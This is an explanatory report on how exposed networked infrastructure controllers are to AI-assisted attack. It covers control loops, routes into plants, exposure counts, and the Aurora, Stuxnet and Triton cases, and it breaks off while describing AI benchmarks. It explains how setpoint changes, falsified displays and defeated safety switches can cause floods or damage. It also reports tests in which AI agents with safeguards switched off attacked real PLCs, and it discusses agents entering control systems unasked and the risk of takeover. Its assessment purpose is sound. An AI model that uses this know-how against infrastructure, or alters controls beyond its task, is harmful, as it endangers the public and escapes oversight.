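# Critical infrastructure reachable through digital networks: how to judge its exposure to AI attack

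## How physical machinery is controlled through networks

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and services that a society cannot do without for long, including electricity, drinking water, food processing, transport and hospitals. Computers now run much of its machinery. Engineers call these computers and the networks that join them operational technology (OT), as distinct from information technology (IT), the office computing that handles email, payroll and customer records. OT monitors physical conditions, such as the level in a tank or the voltage on a line, and changes them by opening valves, starting motors or tripping breakers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) finds OT in all sixteen sectors the US government classes as critical, though some sectors depend on it far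 more than others.

### One pump and one tank

When a pump fills a water tank on a hill, a sensor in the tank can measure the water level and send the measurement to a programmable logic controller (PLC). A PLC is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, motors or breakers. It compares the measured level with its setpoint, the value it is programmed to maintain, and sends a command to an actuator, the part that acts on the physical process. Here, the actuator is the motor that turns the pump.

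Suppose the setpoint is 4 metres, and the engineer who wrote the program allowed 20 centimetres either side to keep the pump from switching on and off every few seconds. The PLC starts the pump when the level falls below 3.8 metres and stops it when the level rises above 4.2 metres. Between those levels, it leaves the pump as it was.

A PLC runs a program like this over and over. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems against real controllers, describes three steps in each pass, or scan: the PLC reads its sensors and stored values, computes what to do, and sends commands to the actuators. The water level responds, and the next scan starts from the new level. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each command feeds back into the next decision. A loop may take from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

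This repetition can either undo an intruder's change or sustain its effect. If an intruder changes only the command to the pump, the next scan may overwrite the change, because the PLC recalculates the command from the level and the setpoint. But if the intruder changes the setpoint, the PLC itself will bring the water to the wrong level and hold it there without further intervention.

Staff watch and adjust the tank through an operator screen, called a human-machine interface (HMI). It displays the level and the state of the pump, and an operator can enter a new setpoint on it. The screen shows data from the computers, which may not match what is in the tank. An attacker may use false information to hide an unauthorised change or to provoke operators into a harmful response, and Stouffer and colleagues list this among the incidents that an OT owner should expect.

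A water company with forty such tanks cannot staff each one, so it uses supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), software that lets operators monitor and control equipment at many sites. A server in the control centre polls each site by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite, perhaps every 5 seconds or every 60, and sends new setpoints when needed. Between polls, the PLC at the tank keeps running its own loop, so a broken link can cut off the control centre's readings without stopping the pump. Refineries and other single-site plants tend to use a similar system, the distributed control system, in which one supervisory computer coordinates many local controllers.

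The last piece is the safety system, which is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when the process passes a limit. On the tank, it might be just a second level switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump, whatever the PLC commands. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites have much more formal safety systems, with their own sensors, logic and actuators. Engineers traditionally kept such systems behind an air gap, meaning they had no network connection to the outside. Some modern designs let the safety system exchange data with the control system, and some put both in a single device. This gives operators more information, but an assessor can no longer assume that the safety system is isolated and has to check at each site.

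The fallback for all of this is manual operation, running the equipment by hand and on site without its networked controls. For the tank, someone drives up the hill and works a switch.

### Why owners connected their equipment

The most obvious reason to connect physical machinery to a network is distance. Pipelines, power lines and sewers cover whole regions, and a control centre lets a small staff run many sites without travelling to them. Field sites often also have a remote link through which a supplier's technician can diagnose and repair equipment. Guidance from the British National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in six other countries (UK NCSC, 2026) lists real-time analytics, remote monitoring and administration, and predictive maintenance (replacing a part shortly before it fails) as the benefits that owners want. The guidance asks owners to document each connection rather than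 give up these benefits. The record should state the connection's purpose, what a compromise could do, and whether the process could continue by hand if the link failed.

Early OT used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols and had little contact with other systems. Cheap, standard network technology has since replaced much of this, making OT more like IT and much less isolated. Manufacturers designed OT devices for closed networks, and New Zealand's NCSC concludes in *Preventing unintentional OT exposure* (2025) that most therefore lack adequate built-in security. It adds that anyone can find internet-facing devices with commonly available tools.

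### How OT differs from office computing

An office computer lasts three to five years, but Stouffer and colleagues put the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer. A controller in service today may therefore predate most of the threats it faces. It may also lack the memory or computing power for encryption, error logging or even password protection, and there may be no way to add them.

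Software updates are slow partly because many industrial processes run continuously, and owners have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Both the supplier and the owner also need to test a change before anyone installs it, because a faulty update can stop production or cause greater harm. *Securing Operational Technology*, from Ireland's NCSC, adds that owners may need the manufacturer's approval before they apply a patch, and that the tools that scan for flaws can disturb older devices. Some products no longer receive patches. The UK's NCSC advises owners to treat these products as untrusted and to regard any protective measures around them as temporary until the products are replaced.

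OT also has different security priorities from an office. In an office, the main worry is usually that somebody will steal or alter data, and a few minutes of downtime do little harm. In OT, human safety comes first, then keeping the process running correctly, and secrecy matters less than either. Stouffer and colleagues write, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." This rules out some ordinary security measures. For example, locking a user out after several wrong passwords is sensible for email but could be dangerous when an operator has to stop a pump in an emergency.

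NIST began revising the guide with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). These differences are unlikely to change in a new edition, because they come from the machinery rather than from current security practice.

Some peculiarities of OT hinder attackers rather than help them. The same pump command may be a named item on one make of PLC and only a numbered location on another, where the owner's engineers decided which number belongs to which pump. An intruder who reaches a PLC may therefore find a few hundred unlabelled values, whereas one who breaks into an office computer usually finds familiar software.

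### From a reachable controller to a flooded street

News of an attack on infrastructure can mean anything from a scan of an address to a burst main. An assessment has to keep four stages apart:

1. Being reachable. The controller can receive a message from an outside network, directly or through other machines. This does not imply that the sender controls anything.
2. Gaining access. The outsider can read values from the controller or the operator screen, or can make the controller accept a change.
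3. Changing the process. The pump starts or stops, or the water level moves, because of what the outsider did.
4. Sustaining a physical effect. The change lasts long enough to matter, in spite of the control program, the safety system and the staff. The tank overflows, or runs dry.

A physical effect here means a change in the real process, rather than access to a computer. How long an intruder must sustain that change depends on the equipment, such as a tank's spare volume and flow rate.

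Zhou and colleagues built their test around much the same divisions. They gave AI systems a network route to a commercial PLC and a harmful objective, then checked progress at six points. Three checks concern communication with the PLC: finding the service, reading valid data, and getting a change accepted. The other three concern the process: changing a value that the control loop uses, causing a disturbance that persists, and holding the full harmful condition for even longer. The test separates these steps because a PLC can accept a change to a value that doesn't affect the process, the control program can overwrite a relevant change, and a real disturbance can be too weak or too brief to do damage. A little under a third of the test runs completed the final step. Every run began with a reachable controller, so the test covers the later stages and doesn't measure how many real controllers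 are within reach.

Since 27 July 2026, water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states have reported intrusions to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, describes how attackers got into programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that were reachable from the internet and changed their settings. The owners could then no longer monitor their equipment, and sometimes could not control it. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, while others were less affected. The severity depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, what the equipment was for, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Attackers could sometimes cause harm without commanding a pump, by taking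 the controls away from the people who normally use them.

The FBI and EPA also observed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several of the victims, which may have let the attackers repeat one success at many sites. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. A hundred utilities are much harder to attack if each has a different setup than if they all share one. Common causes are also central to the largest question about AI and infrastructure, which is whether many failures together could amount to a takeover. In a takeover, an AI or people using one would control essential systems in a way the rest of society could not reverse.

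### The three roles of AI

AI can be a human attacker's tool, an agent acting without instruction, or a component the owner has installed in the controls. These roles call for different evidence and partly different defences.

In the most familiar case, a human attacker picks the target, intends the damage, and uses AI to write code, explain an unfamiliar device or search for a way in. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned in August that attackers were using AI-generated code in reconnaissance and capability development against PLCs in the United States. In the accompanying advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the agency wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working attack tools. If that is right, the slow patching of OT becomes more dangerous, because known flaws stay open for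 years while the skill needed to exploit them falls. The claim is only about the effort of getting in, so it doesn't establish how often an attacker who gets in can sustain a physical effect.

The second role requires an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. The model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. Here, an agent acts without instruction when it enters or alters a control system that nobody told it to touch, perhaps because doing so helped with some other task. An agent that works unsupervised towards a harmful goal that a person gave it is still acting on instruction. The agents in *PLCBench* found their own route, but Zhou and colleagues had supplied the objective. Such tests measure what an agent can do, and a high score does not show that the agent would do it unasked.

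Researchers often run such tests in a cyber range, an isolated copy or simulation of a network where they can try out attacks and defences. Zhou and colleagues used real PLCs and simulated only the physical process that the PLCs controlled.

An AI component installed in a plant can cause harm without an intruder. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, describe where AI is or could be used in an industrial plant. Some recent PLCs run small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads. At higher levels, models examine SCADA data for early signs of failing equipment and recommend maintenance. Large language models are mostly used on the business side, with data exported from the OT network. An assessor needs to know whether the component only reads and advises or can also issue commands. A model that advises can mislead an operator, but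 a mistaken output from a model that commands a pump can change the process directly. Such a model is past the first two stages from the day of installation, because the owner gave it the connection and the access.

An attacker who cannot reach a machine's programmable logic controller (PLC) may still be able to feed false data to the AI model that advises the machine's operators. Some operational technology (OT) devices with built-in AI also need an internet connection to work, which connects a previously isolated machine to the outside.

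## Finding which machines can be reached

An assessment starts with a list of every path by which a message or file from outside can reach a controller. The UK NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, written with agencies in six other countries, warns that owners often lack a full picture of their OT because it is large, complicated and old. The guidance counts any connection that leaves the OT network as external, including one to a supplier or to the owner's own offices, so a plant with no internet connection can still have a dozen external connections.

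Design drawings, the configuration files of controllers and network equipment, and long-serving staff can already provide much of the information. Passive monitoring, which records traffic without sending any, can show what the drawings leave out. Active scanning sends messages to find devices that have not sent any traffic. This puts old controllers at risk, so the NCSC wants the manufacturer to have tested the method first. An owner who cannot cover everything at once should begin with the systems whose failure would do the most harm, and with outside connections that can be used to change settings or control the process.

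### The routes in

The simplest way to reach a machine is through a controller connected directly to the internet. It may be online because staff wanted to check a pump from home, or because someone misconfigured a network. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025), a worldwide census of exposed devices, reports one on the network of one of Northern Europe's largest energy providers. The company confirmed that the device was real and the exposure accidental. The researchers also wrote to four industrial plants in Germany. Ninety days later, none had replied and their controllers were still online.

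Suppliers and integrators (contractors who assemble equipment from several makers into a working system) often set up their own remote access for repairs. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) notes that contractors, as well as owners, make risk trade-offs when setting up this access. An owner may have no record of who chose the settings for a working remote login on site.

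Cellular modems connect pump houses, substations and wells where a cable would be expensive or impossible. A contractor can install one without touching the owner's main network, so the people who run that network may never know about it. CISA (2026) warned in its 30 July alert on the attacks against water utilities that even utilities with mature security may have undocumented modems that their routine scans miss. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers hit more than 100 exposed systems in the sector that month, and that many of the controllers were connected directly to a modem with no firewall.

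Links between the office and control networks exist because managers want production figures and engineers want to work from their desks. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes an intruder who enters the office network, finds an engineering workstation or SCADA server connected to both networks, and sends commands from there. An AI agent with access to office systems could come across the same machine. These links are easy to forget because nobody has the job of closing them when they are no longer needed.

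Hammer's essay, drawn largely from official US documents, describes a ransomware attack on a gas pipeline company in February 2020. The ransomware spread from the company's office network to its control network and encrypted the screens staff used to monitor the pipeline. It did not affect the controllers, and the company kept control throughout. The company still shut the pipeline for about two days because staff could no longer see what it was doing.

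With cloud services, the equipment usually opens the connection. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, notes that some newer PLCs can send data directly to cloud platforms. In one of Hammer's examples, a substation transformer samples its own oil for gases that give the owner early warning of a breakdown, and sends the results to the equipment maker's website. A scan from outside may miss a connection opened from inside, and the connection may have come as a standard feature of the product. The inventory should record whether anything can come back through it, such as a command or a new setting.

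Attackers can reach a site with no permanent connection through software updates, since somebody has to bring the new code in. The owner seldom knows everything an update contains. Umbelino gives the example of one software package that runs control programs on hardware from more than 500 makers, so a flaw in it can enter a plant under many different brand names. The NCSC suggests asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

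USB sticks and service laptops carry programs and files to machines that have no network connection, and a network diagram doesn't show them. The best-known attack on industrial controllers, against Iran's nuclear programme, went through the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. Most accounts say that the site was air-gapped and that the attack probably got in on a USB stick.

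Radio connects meters, tanks and remote valves without the cost of a cable. The signal reaches beyond the site's fence, and a scan of internet addresses won't find it. Exposure depends heavily on whether the device can receive as well as send. Hammer notes that older gas meters only broadcast their readings and have no valve, while the newest have two-way communication and a valve that the utility can shut remotely. An inventory that lists both as "radio meter" omits this difference, which an assessor needs to know. Assessors also need to check whether satellite links can both send and receive.

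### How many devices are exposed

Several companies continuously scan the public internet, sending messages to each address and recording what responds. Researchers then search the results for industrial equipment. *2026 State of the Internet*, from one of these companies (Censys, 2026), gives the newest figure, an average of about 134,000 exposed industrial hosts in early 2026, up about 4% from 2024. A host is anything that responds at one internet address, so it may be a controller, an operator screen or a modem.

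| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts running industrial services or related software | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025, by month | Addresses answering in any of 15 industrial protocols | About 180,000 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | January 2025 | Hosts completing an exchange in any of 17 industrial protocols | About 150,000, roughly a quarter of them suspected decoys |
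| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published August 2025 | Devices in one scanning company's database, across 15 protocols | 68,243 |

These totals differ mainly because the studies used different methods. Rodda and Mavroudis used a database that can't search directly for many industrial protocols, so they searched for identifying text in the replies and probably missed devices that gave none. Mladenov and colleagues counted a host only if it completed an exchange in an industrial protocol. When they instead searched for hosts that had the usual port for such a protocol open, they found about 23 times as many, and the extra ones were not industrial control systems. If a quarter of the Censys hosts are also decoys, about 100,000 are real, which is a reasonable working estimate to within an order of magnitude.

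The United States has more than 40,000 of the hosts in the Censys count, or 32%. Turkey is second, with fewer than 10,000. Europe's share fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32%, and Censys doesn't claim to know why. Raw totals make small countries look less exposed, so Umbelino also compared exposure with industrial energy use. By his count, Portugal has 1,100 exposures and the United Kingdom 2,600, but Portugal has about four times as many for each unit of energy its industry consumes. The adjustment is coarse, because a few smelters that use a lot of energy can make a country look less exposed than it is.

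Many of the devices do fairly routine work. Of the roughly 120,000 hosts that Mladenov and colleagues judged potentially real in April 2024, up to 32,000 used protocols for heating, lighting and other building systems. About 7,700 used a protocol for controlling power grids, and 5,400 were gauges on fuel or water tanks. The largest group, about 49,000, used a general-purpose protocol common to many industries, so it is hard to tell what the equipment does. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) counted 4,148 hosts worldwide from the manufacturer Rockwell on 30 July, and 4,117 from one range of the Siemens S7 controllers that the NSA warned about in August.

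### What the counts miss and what they inflate

A count of exposed controllers leaves out most of those that an intruder could reach through another machine. Such a controller may sit behind an operator screen that is on the internet, or behind an office network. Exposed screens used to be hard to find in bulk because a person had to look at each screenshot. Rodda and Mavroudis report that scanning services now use machine learning to classify the screenshots, which helps attackers as much as researchers.

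Counts of reachable machines can vary widely even for a single manufacturer. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) reports counts of Rockwell hosts in the United States this year ranging from 1,610 to 3,891. Cheek works for Flare, a company that sells exposure monitoring, but he explains his method and its weaknesses in unusual detail. More than a third of the Rockwell hosts in the worldwide Censys data were cellular modems with a controller behind them, so the figure counts entry points rather than controllers. One site can also appear many times. Cheek merged hosts with neighbouring addresses in a sample of 434 US hosts, which reduced them to 285 probable sites. The sample wasn't random, and the rule sometimes merges separate sites or splits one site in two. He estimates that 1,600 to 2,100 Rockwell sites are reachable in the United States at any moment.

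The number of controllers found also depends on how long the search lasts. Cheek found 1,512 in a single collection and 2,810 over a month. He attributes the gap to links that drop out and return, because only 28 of 2,623 identifiable devices had changed address. Umbelino, who studied devices from many manufacturers worldwide, reports that addresses change often. If they do, a monthly total counts some devices twice. If the gap comes from dropped links instead, a single day's scan misses nearly half the controllers. Cheek and Umbelino could both be right about their own data, so the safe reading for an owner is that one clean scan doesn't prove that no devices can be reached.

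Decoys inflate counts of reachable machines. Researchers set up imitation controllers, called honeypots, to study how attackers behave, and good ones are hard to tell from real controllers. *ICSLure* (2025) describes a decoy of a wind farm's control network, whose controller two scanning services classified as industrial equipment. The share of suspected decoys in the Mladenov census rose from 15% in April 2024 to 25% in January 2025. The census researchers identified decoys by signs such as an address in a data centre or an implausible number of open services, so they will have missed more convincing ones.

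A scan also usually can't show what a device is for, so a gauge that only reports a level counts the same as a PLC that runs a pump. Maps are even less reliable, because about 70% of the hosts in the Censys count are on consumer and mobile networks. For these hosts, the public record often lists the phone company rather than the equipment's owner, and the listed location may be where the carrier's traffic joins the internet. As a result, a researcher who finds an exposed pump controller often can't find out whom to notify.

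### Testing an air gap

Owners who call a system air-gapped often mean something weaker, such as that it sits behind a firewall or has no web browser. A system behind a firewall is still connected, and somebody can change the rules that control what gets through. In other cases the system was air-gapped when the plant opened, but people tend to add links to office systems, suppliers and cloud services one at a time, years after anyone drew the network diagram.

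To test the claim that a system is isolated, an assessor has to establish the system's boundary and look for anything that crosses it. This means tracing cables and aerials on site, checking for computers with two network connections, and reading the settings of the network equipment. It also means asking each supplier what it has installed and comparing the answers with purchase records and mobile phone bills. Passive monitoring should run long enough to catch intermittent links. The assessor also has to check what people carry across the boundary. If staff can't explain how the last software update got onto the controller, they haven't shown that the system is isolated.

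Some systems cannot be reached through a network. A level switch that cuts power to a pump through its own wire cannot receive messages, and neither can a gas meter that only transmits. Older plants may have whole control rooms like this. Nobody knows how many, because internet scans can't detect them, and a device missing from a scan could be either air-gapped or reachable by an unlisted path through another machine. An assessor should accept that a system is isolated when the owner can demonstrate it for a stated boundary on a stated date.

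Sceptics are also right that reachability alone proves little. Cheek's data show that a device answers, but not whether it has a password, what software version it runs or whether it controls anything important. The FBI and EPA found that such details affected the harm done in the July attacks. An exposed address is therefore a poor basis for predicting a flood, though it is still a good reason to disconnect the device today.

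### Signs of a bad inventory

Errors in an inventory often show up as small discrepancies. For example, the phone bill may list eleven SIM cards when the inventory lists nine modems, a supplier's technician may know a login the plant manager doesn't know about, or monitoring may pick up traffic from an address that isn't on any drawing. The NCSC advises owners to check whether each such change was planned and, if so, to record it. A change that nobody planned is either a forgotten connection or the work of an intruder.

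Old accounts reveal as much as old hardware about which machines can be reached. Hammer reports that the EPA, inspecting US water systems, found former employees who still had access, and that the intruders at Colonial Pipeline in 2021 used an old remote-access account with no second login check. A former contractor's active account is harder to spot than a stray modem because there is no device on site to find, and a login through it can look like routine maintenance.

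## Tracing a command to its physical effect

An intruder who can write to a controller may still be unable to cause a lasting physical effect, because control logic, mechanical limits, safety systems and staff can all prevent it. An assessor therefore has to ask, for each command, what would stop it from having that effect.

### What stands in the way

The intruder needs to know which value to change. Researchers call this knowledge process comprehension, and *PCaaD* (2021), a paper on automating attacks against industrial processes, describes it as the main challenge once an intruder has access. No single source gives an intruder enough of it. The controller on a water tank may hold the pump command and the water level, but probably not the size of the tank, the town's demand at night or where a spill would go. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*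 (2022) considers an attacker who can falsify one sensor but has no simulation of the plant. This attacker can't reliably predict what the false reading will do, and the longer the attack goes on, the more likely somebody is to detect it.

The control program is the next obstacle, because the programmable logic controller (PLC) running it may overwrite a forged command on its next scan. An intruder can avoid this by changing a setpoint, falsifying a sensor reading or replacing the program.

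When a physical process is slow, the owner has more time to respond. A large tank takes hours to fill, but a circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so a delay that is harmless at one site can be ruinous at another. Mechanical limits can also rule out some effects. A pump can't deliver more than its capacity, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the computers command.

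Safety systems protect best when they share little with the controls. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a security company's report on an attack against a safety system, explains that safety controllers are generally PLCs built to stricter standards. The controller model attacked has three processors that run the same program and vote on each result, and the system takes a processor out of service if it disagrees with the other two. This protects against a fault in one processor, but not against an intruder who puts the same bad program on all three.

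If the safety system shares a network with the controls, an intruder on that network can attack the safety controller directly. A stricter design puts a firewall between them that lets data leave the safety system but blocks changes to it. Engineers then have to go to the safety workstation in person to change the program, which they should seldom need to do.

Staff may notice what the instruments don't show, but not always. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian generator that was connected to the grid while as far out of step with it as possible. The staff were unaware that this had happened, even though it was an accident that nobody was trying to hide.

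Intruders can also give themselves away before they do any damage. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) estimates that they may need months or years after breaking in to learn how a process behaves and how to control it. The defenders' best chance of stopping them is to notice oddities in the physical process during that time. This is difficult because network staff and process operators often don't understand each other's systems.

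### A worked example: the tank

Suppose a tank can hold 1,000 cubic metres and is 60% full, which leaves 400 cubic metres free. The town draws 80 cubic metres an hour. An intruder forces the inflow to 200 cubic metres an hour and keeps it there, so the tank gains 120 cubic metres an hour. It overflows after 400 ÷ 120 hours, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

Adding a float switch at 95% that cuts power to the pump through its own wire would prevent the flood. The water would reach the switch after 350 ÷ 120 hours, or 2 hours 55 minutes, and the inflow would stop with 25 minutes to spare. The intruder could still cause a shortage. If the pump stayed off until somebody reset it, the town would empty the tank in just under 12 hours.

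The answer depends heavily on figures an outsider may not have. If the pump could deliver only 100 cubic metres an hour, the tank would take 20 hours to overflow. If the inflow were 200 cubic metres an hour and demand fell to 20 at night, it would take about 2 hours 13 minutes.

**The switch depends on the controller.** Suppose the float switch sends its signal to the PLC, and the PLC's program controls whether the pump stops. An intruder who controls that program can make it ignore the switch, and the tank overflows after 3 hours 20 minutes, as it would with no switch. Both arrangements have a float switch at 95% and can look much the same on an equipment list, so the assessor has to find out where the switch's wire goes.

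**The screen shows a false level.** With a true reading, operators would see the level climb by 12 percentage points an hour. An alarm set at 80% would sound after 1 hour 40 minutes and leave them another 1 hour 40 minutes to act, or 40 minutes if somebody has to drive for an hour to reach the pump. But if the intruder holds the displayed level at 60%, the operators see nothing wrong, and an alarm that uses the same reading never sounds. An independent float switch still works, because the water moves it. The false screen leads to a flood only if the switch also fails or depends on the same controller.

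**Staff visit every eight hours.** Without a working switch or a true reading, the owner is relying on these visits. If the attack starts at a random time, the chance that somebody arrives before the tank overflows is about 42%. An intruder who knows the rota could start just after a visit, and the tank would then overflow for 4 hours 40 minutes, spilling 560 cubic metres. To be sure of arriving in time, staff would have to visit at least every 3 hours 20 minutes and look at the water itself, rather than at a local screen connected to the same PLC. Eight-hourly visits work well alongside an independent switch, because somebody would find the stopped pump long before the town ran out of water.

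### The Aurora generator test

Some equipment allows far less than three hours. In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator in a demonstration for the US Department of Homeland Security by operating a circuit breaker, the switch that connects a generator to the grid. A generator has to turn in step with the grid. If it reconnects out of step, the grid wrenches its shaft round. According to EPRI, an American electricity research institute, the repeated reconnections put the generator under high mechanical stress and finally damaged it.

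The Aurora test showed that ordinary switching can destroy heavy machinery. Engineers already knew that connecting a generator out of step was dangerous. Power Magazine points out that the test drew attention to the fact that somebody could do it on purpose, through a computer or by hand.

Specialists in relays, the devices that tell breakers when to open and close, planned the test, and their expertise is fairly common. Control Global's *18 years later* says they used the relays' existing settings and wrote no code. *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), from the same trade publication, argues that any competent engineer in power system protection could cause such damage with public information. That may be right about the physics, but the laboratory was testing equipment it had prepared for the purpose. An attacker would also have to gain access, find the right breaker and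 avoid being stopped.

People still disagree about whether the generator had normal protection. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) attributes the damage to breaker operations without a synchronism check, a function that stops an out-of-step generator from connecting. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* disputes this, saying that all the usual protection was on, including the synchronism check, and that independent consultants had configured the protection. Power Magazine also reports that nobody disabled the check.

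If GE is right, the test mainly shows the danger of one missing safeguard, but if the other two accounts are right, a generator with standard protection can also be at risk. None of these accounts is the laboratory's own test report, so an owner would do better to have an engineer check whether each generator's protection would block an out-of-step reconnection at every breaker that could cause one.

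### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed. Many news organisations attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has openly admitted it. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses the code and the plant, and traces the attack through three layers. The malware spread through ordinary computers, manipulated the industrial controllers, and damaged the centrifuges by exploiting their fragile rotors.

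Langner distinguishes two versions of Stuxnet. The earlier one took over the system that protected the centrifuges, then let the gas pressure inside them rise. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the screens and the software alarms received normal values. The later version changed the rotors' speed. It ran them about a third too fast for 15 minutes, and a month later slowed them almost to a stop before bringing them back up to speed.

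Langner found that the later version, unlike the earlier one, did not replay recorded readings, although most accounts say it did. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, and during the attack the controller stopped updating the value. Any screen that displayed it would have kept showing the last normal speed. Staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

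Stuxnet was a case like the tank with the false level, but at a real plant. It showed that an attacker can manipulate a process while its displays look normal, and that an alarm doesn't help if it takes its readings from the controller under attack.

How much damage Stuxnet did is less certain. A common estimate is about 1,000 destroyed centrifuges, but Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers were infected. He adds that the problems in inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause, since the centrifuges were an unreliable design that often broke anyway. Iran also had about 5,000 spares in the summer of 2010, compared with 4,000 centrifuges in operation. Langner believes the attackers deliberately limited the damage so that it would look like poor reliability.

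The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's valves, sensors and layout, which they could not have learned from its network alone. Langner infers that they tested the malware on a working copy of the plant with real uranium gas, since empty centrifuges respond differently. Even after such testing, a small change to the plant could have made the earlier version of the malware useless, and Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group.

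### Triton

In 2017, intruders put malware, now called Triton, on the safety controllers of a refinery outside the United States. Fortune (2022) reports that an American indictment accuses a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute of taking part. The safety system shut the plant down in June. According to an article reposted on InfoSec News, the owner blamed a mechanical glitch and called in investigators only after another shutdown in August.

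An error by the attackers seems to have caused the shutdowns. The safety controllers detected a fault and stopped the process, as designed. Dragos also found that somebody had left a physical key on the controller in the position that allows program changes. With the key in its normal running position, the intruders could not have rewritten the program at will.

The Triton attack showed that intruders can reach and alter the equipment meant to limit the harm they do, and that a safety system can still fail safe after they get in. The owner lost production both times the system failed safe.

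Dragos judged that stopping the plant took much less knowledge than damaging it would have. Almost any noticeable change to a safety system will make operators stop and investigate. To cause damage, the intruders would have needed to know where removing a safeguard would leave the process out of control, with no mechanical backup. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn this just by spying on the network. Each safety system is also built for its own process, so attackers would have to redo much of the work at the next plant.

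Sources disagree about whether the intruders meant to cause damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) quotes a Justice Department official who said the goal was physical damage. Mandiant, which responded to the incident, had only "moderate confidence" in a similar conclusion, according to Security Affairs. Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye* (2018) reports that investigators found no component built to do damage. But the intruders carried on after the June shutdown, so damage seems a likelier aim than a shutdown alone. Nobody has shown that they knew enough about the refinery to cause that damage.

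A smaller disagreement concerns how the attackers got that far. Dragos wrote at first that the malware exploited no flaw in the product. Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* reports that the manufacturer later said the malware had exploited a previously unknown flaw.

### Does an attacker still need rare knowledge?

Stuxnet and Triton supported the comforting belief that many people can break into a control system but very few can do serious physical damage with it. On this view, the main protection is that few people understand both the computers and the physical process. That would explain why Stuxnet's developers needed a replica plant, and why the Triton attackers reached a safety system but caused only two shutdowns.

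Langner, who documented the expertise behind Stuxnet, doesn't think later attackers would need as much. He estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, an expense that attackers who don't mind being discovered could avoid. Most power stations and chemical plants also use standard products from a handful of suppliers, so much of what an engineer learns about one plant applies to others. An attacker could give up precision and hit many ordinary sites instead of a single secret site. *PCaaD* argued in 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, that software could automate much of the work of understanding and manipulating a process.

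The belief was therefore always better supported for some kinds of harm than for others. Precise, hidden destruction at an unusual plant seems to have needed rare knowledge, but cruder effects need less. The attacks on Ukraine's grid cut power by switching equipment off, and this July's attackers caused flooding at some American water utilities after changing controller settings.

AI reopens the question because much of this knowledge is written down. Textbooks and manuals explain how pumps, relays and safety systems work, and a language model may already have learned from them. Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get, but drawings and control programs contain much of it, and a model could read stolen copies far faster than a person. AI agents might also learn about a plant by changing a value and watching what happens, as some did in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

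Other knowledge comes only from experiments, such as how a centrifuge full of uranium gas behaves under too much pressure. An attacker without a replica would need a very good simulation or have to experiment on the live plant, where each trial gives staff another chance to notice. An assessor needs to estimate how much of the knowledge required to damage a given site comes only from experiments, and how much an AI could read or work out after it gets in.

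## Measuring what AI systems can do to industrial controls

In 2026, several groups tested how well AI systems could get into industrial controls and use them. Their headline success rates range from 30% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how they set up the tests. One group gave its models a direct network route to a controller, another started them inside an office network, and a third mostly asked them for plans.

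A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows where the AI started, whether anyone defended the network, whether the equipment was real, what counted as success and whether the model's safeguards were on. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers often switch them off to find out what the model could do without them. The public versions of most leading models keep them, but users can remove them from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

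### Getting through the office network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates a seven-step attack on industrial controls. The AI starts with a foothold in the network and has to get through some ordinary IT as well as the operational technology (OT).

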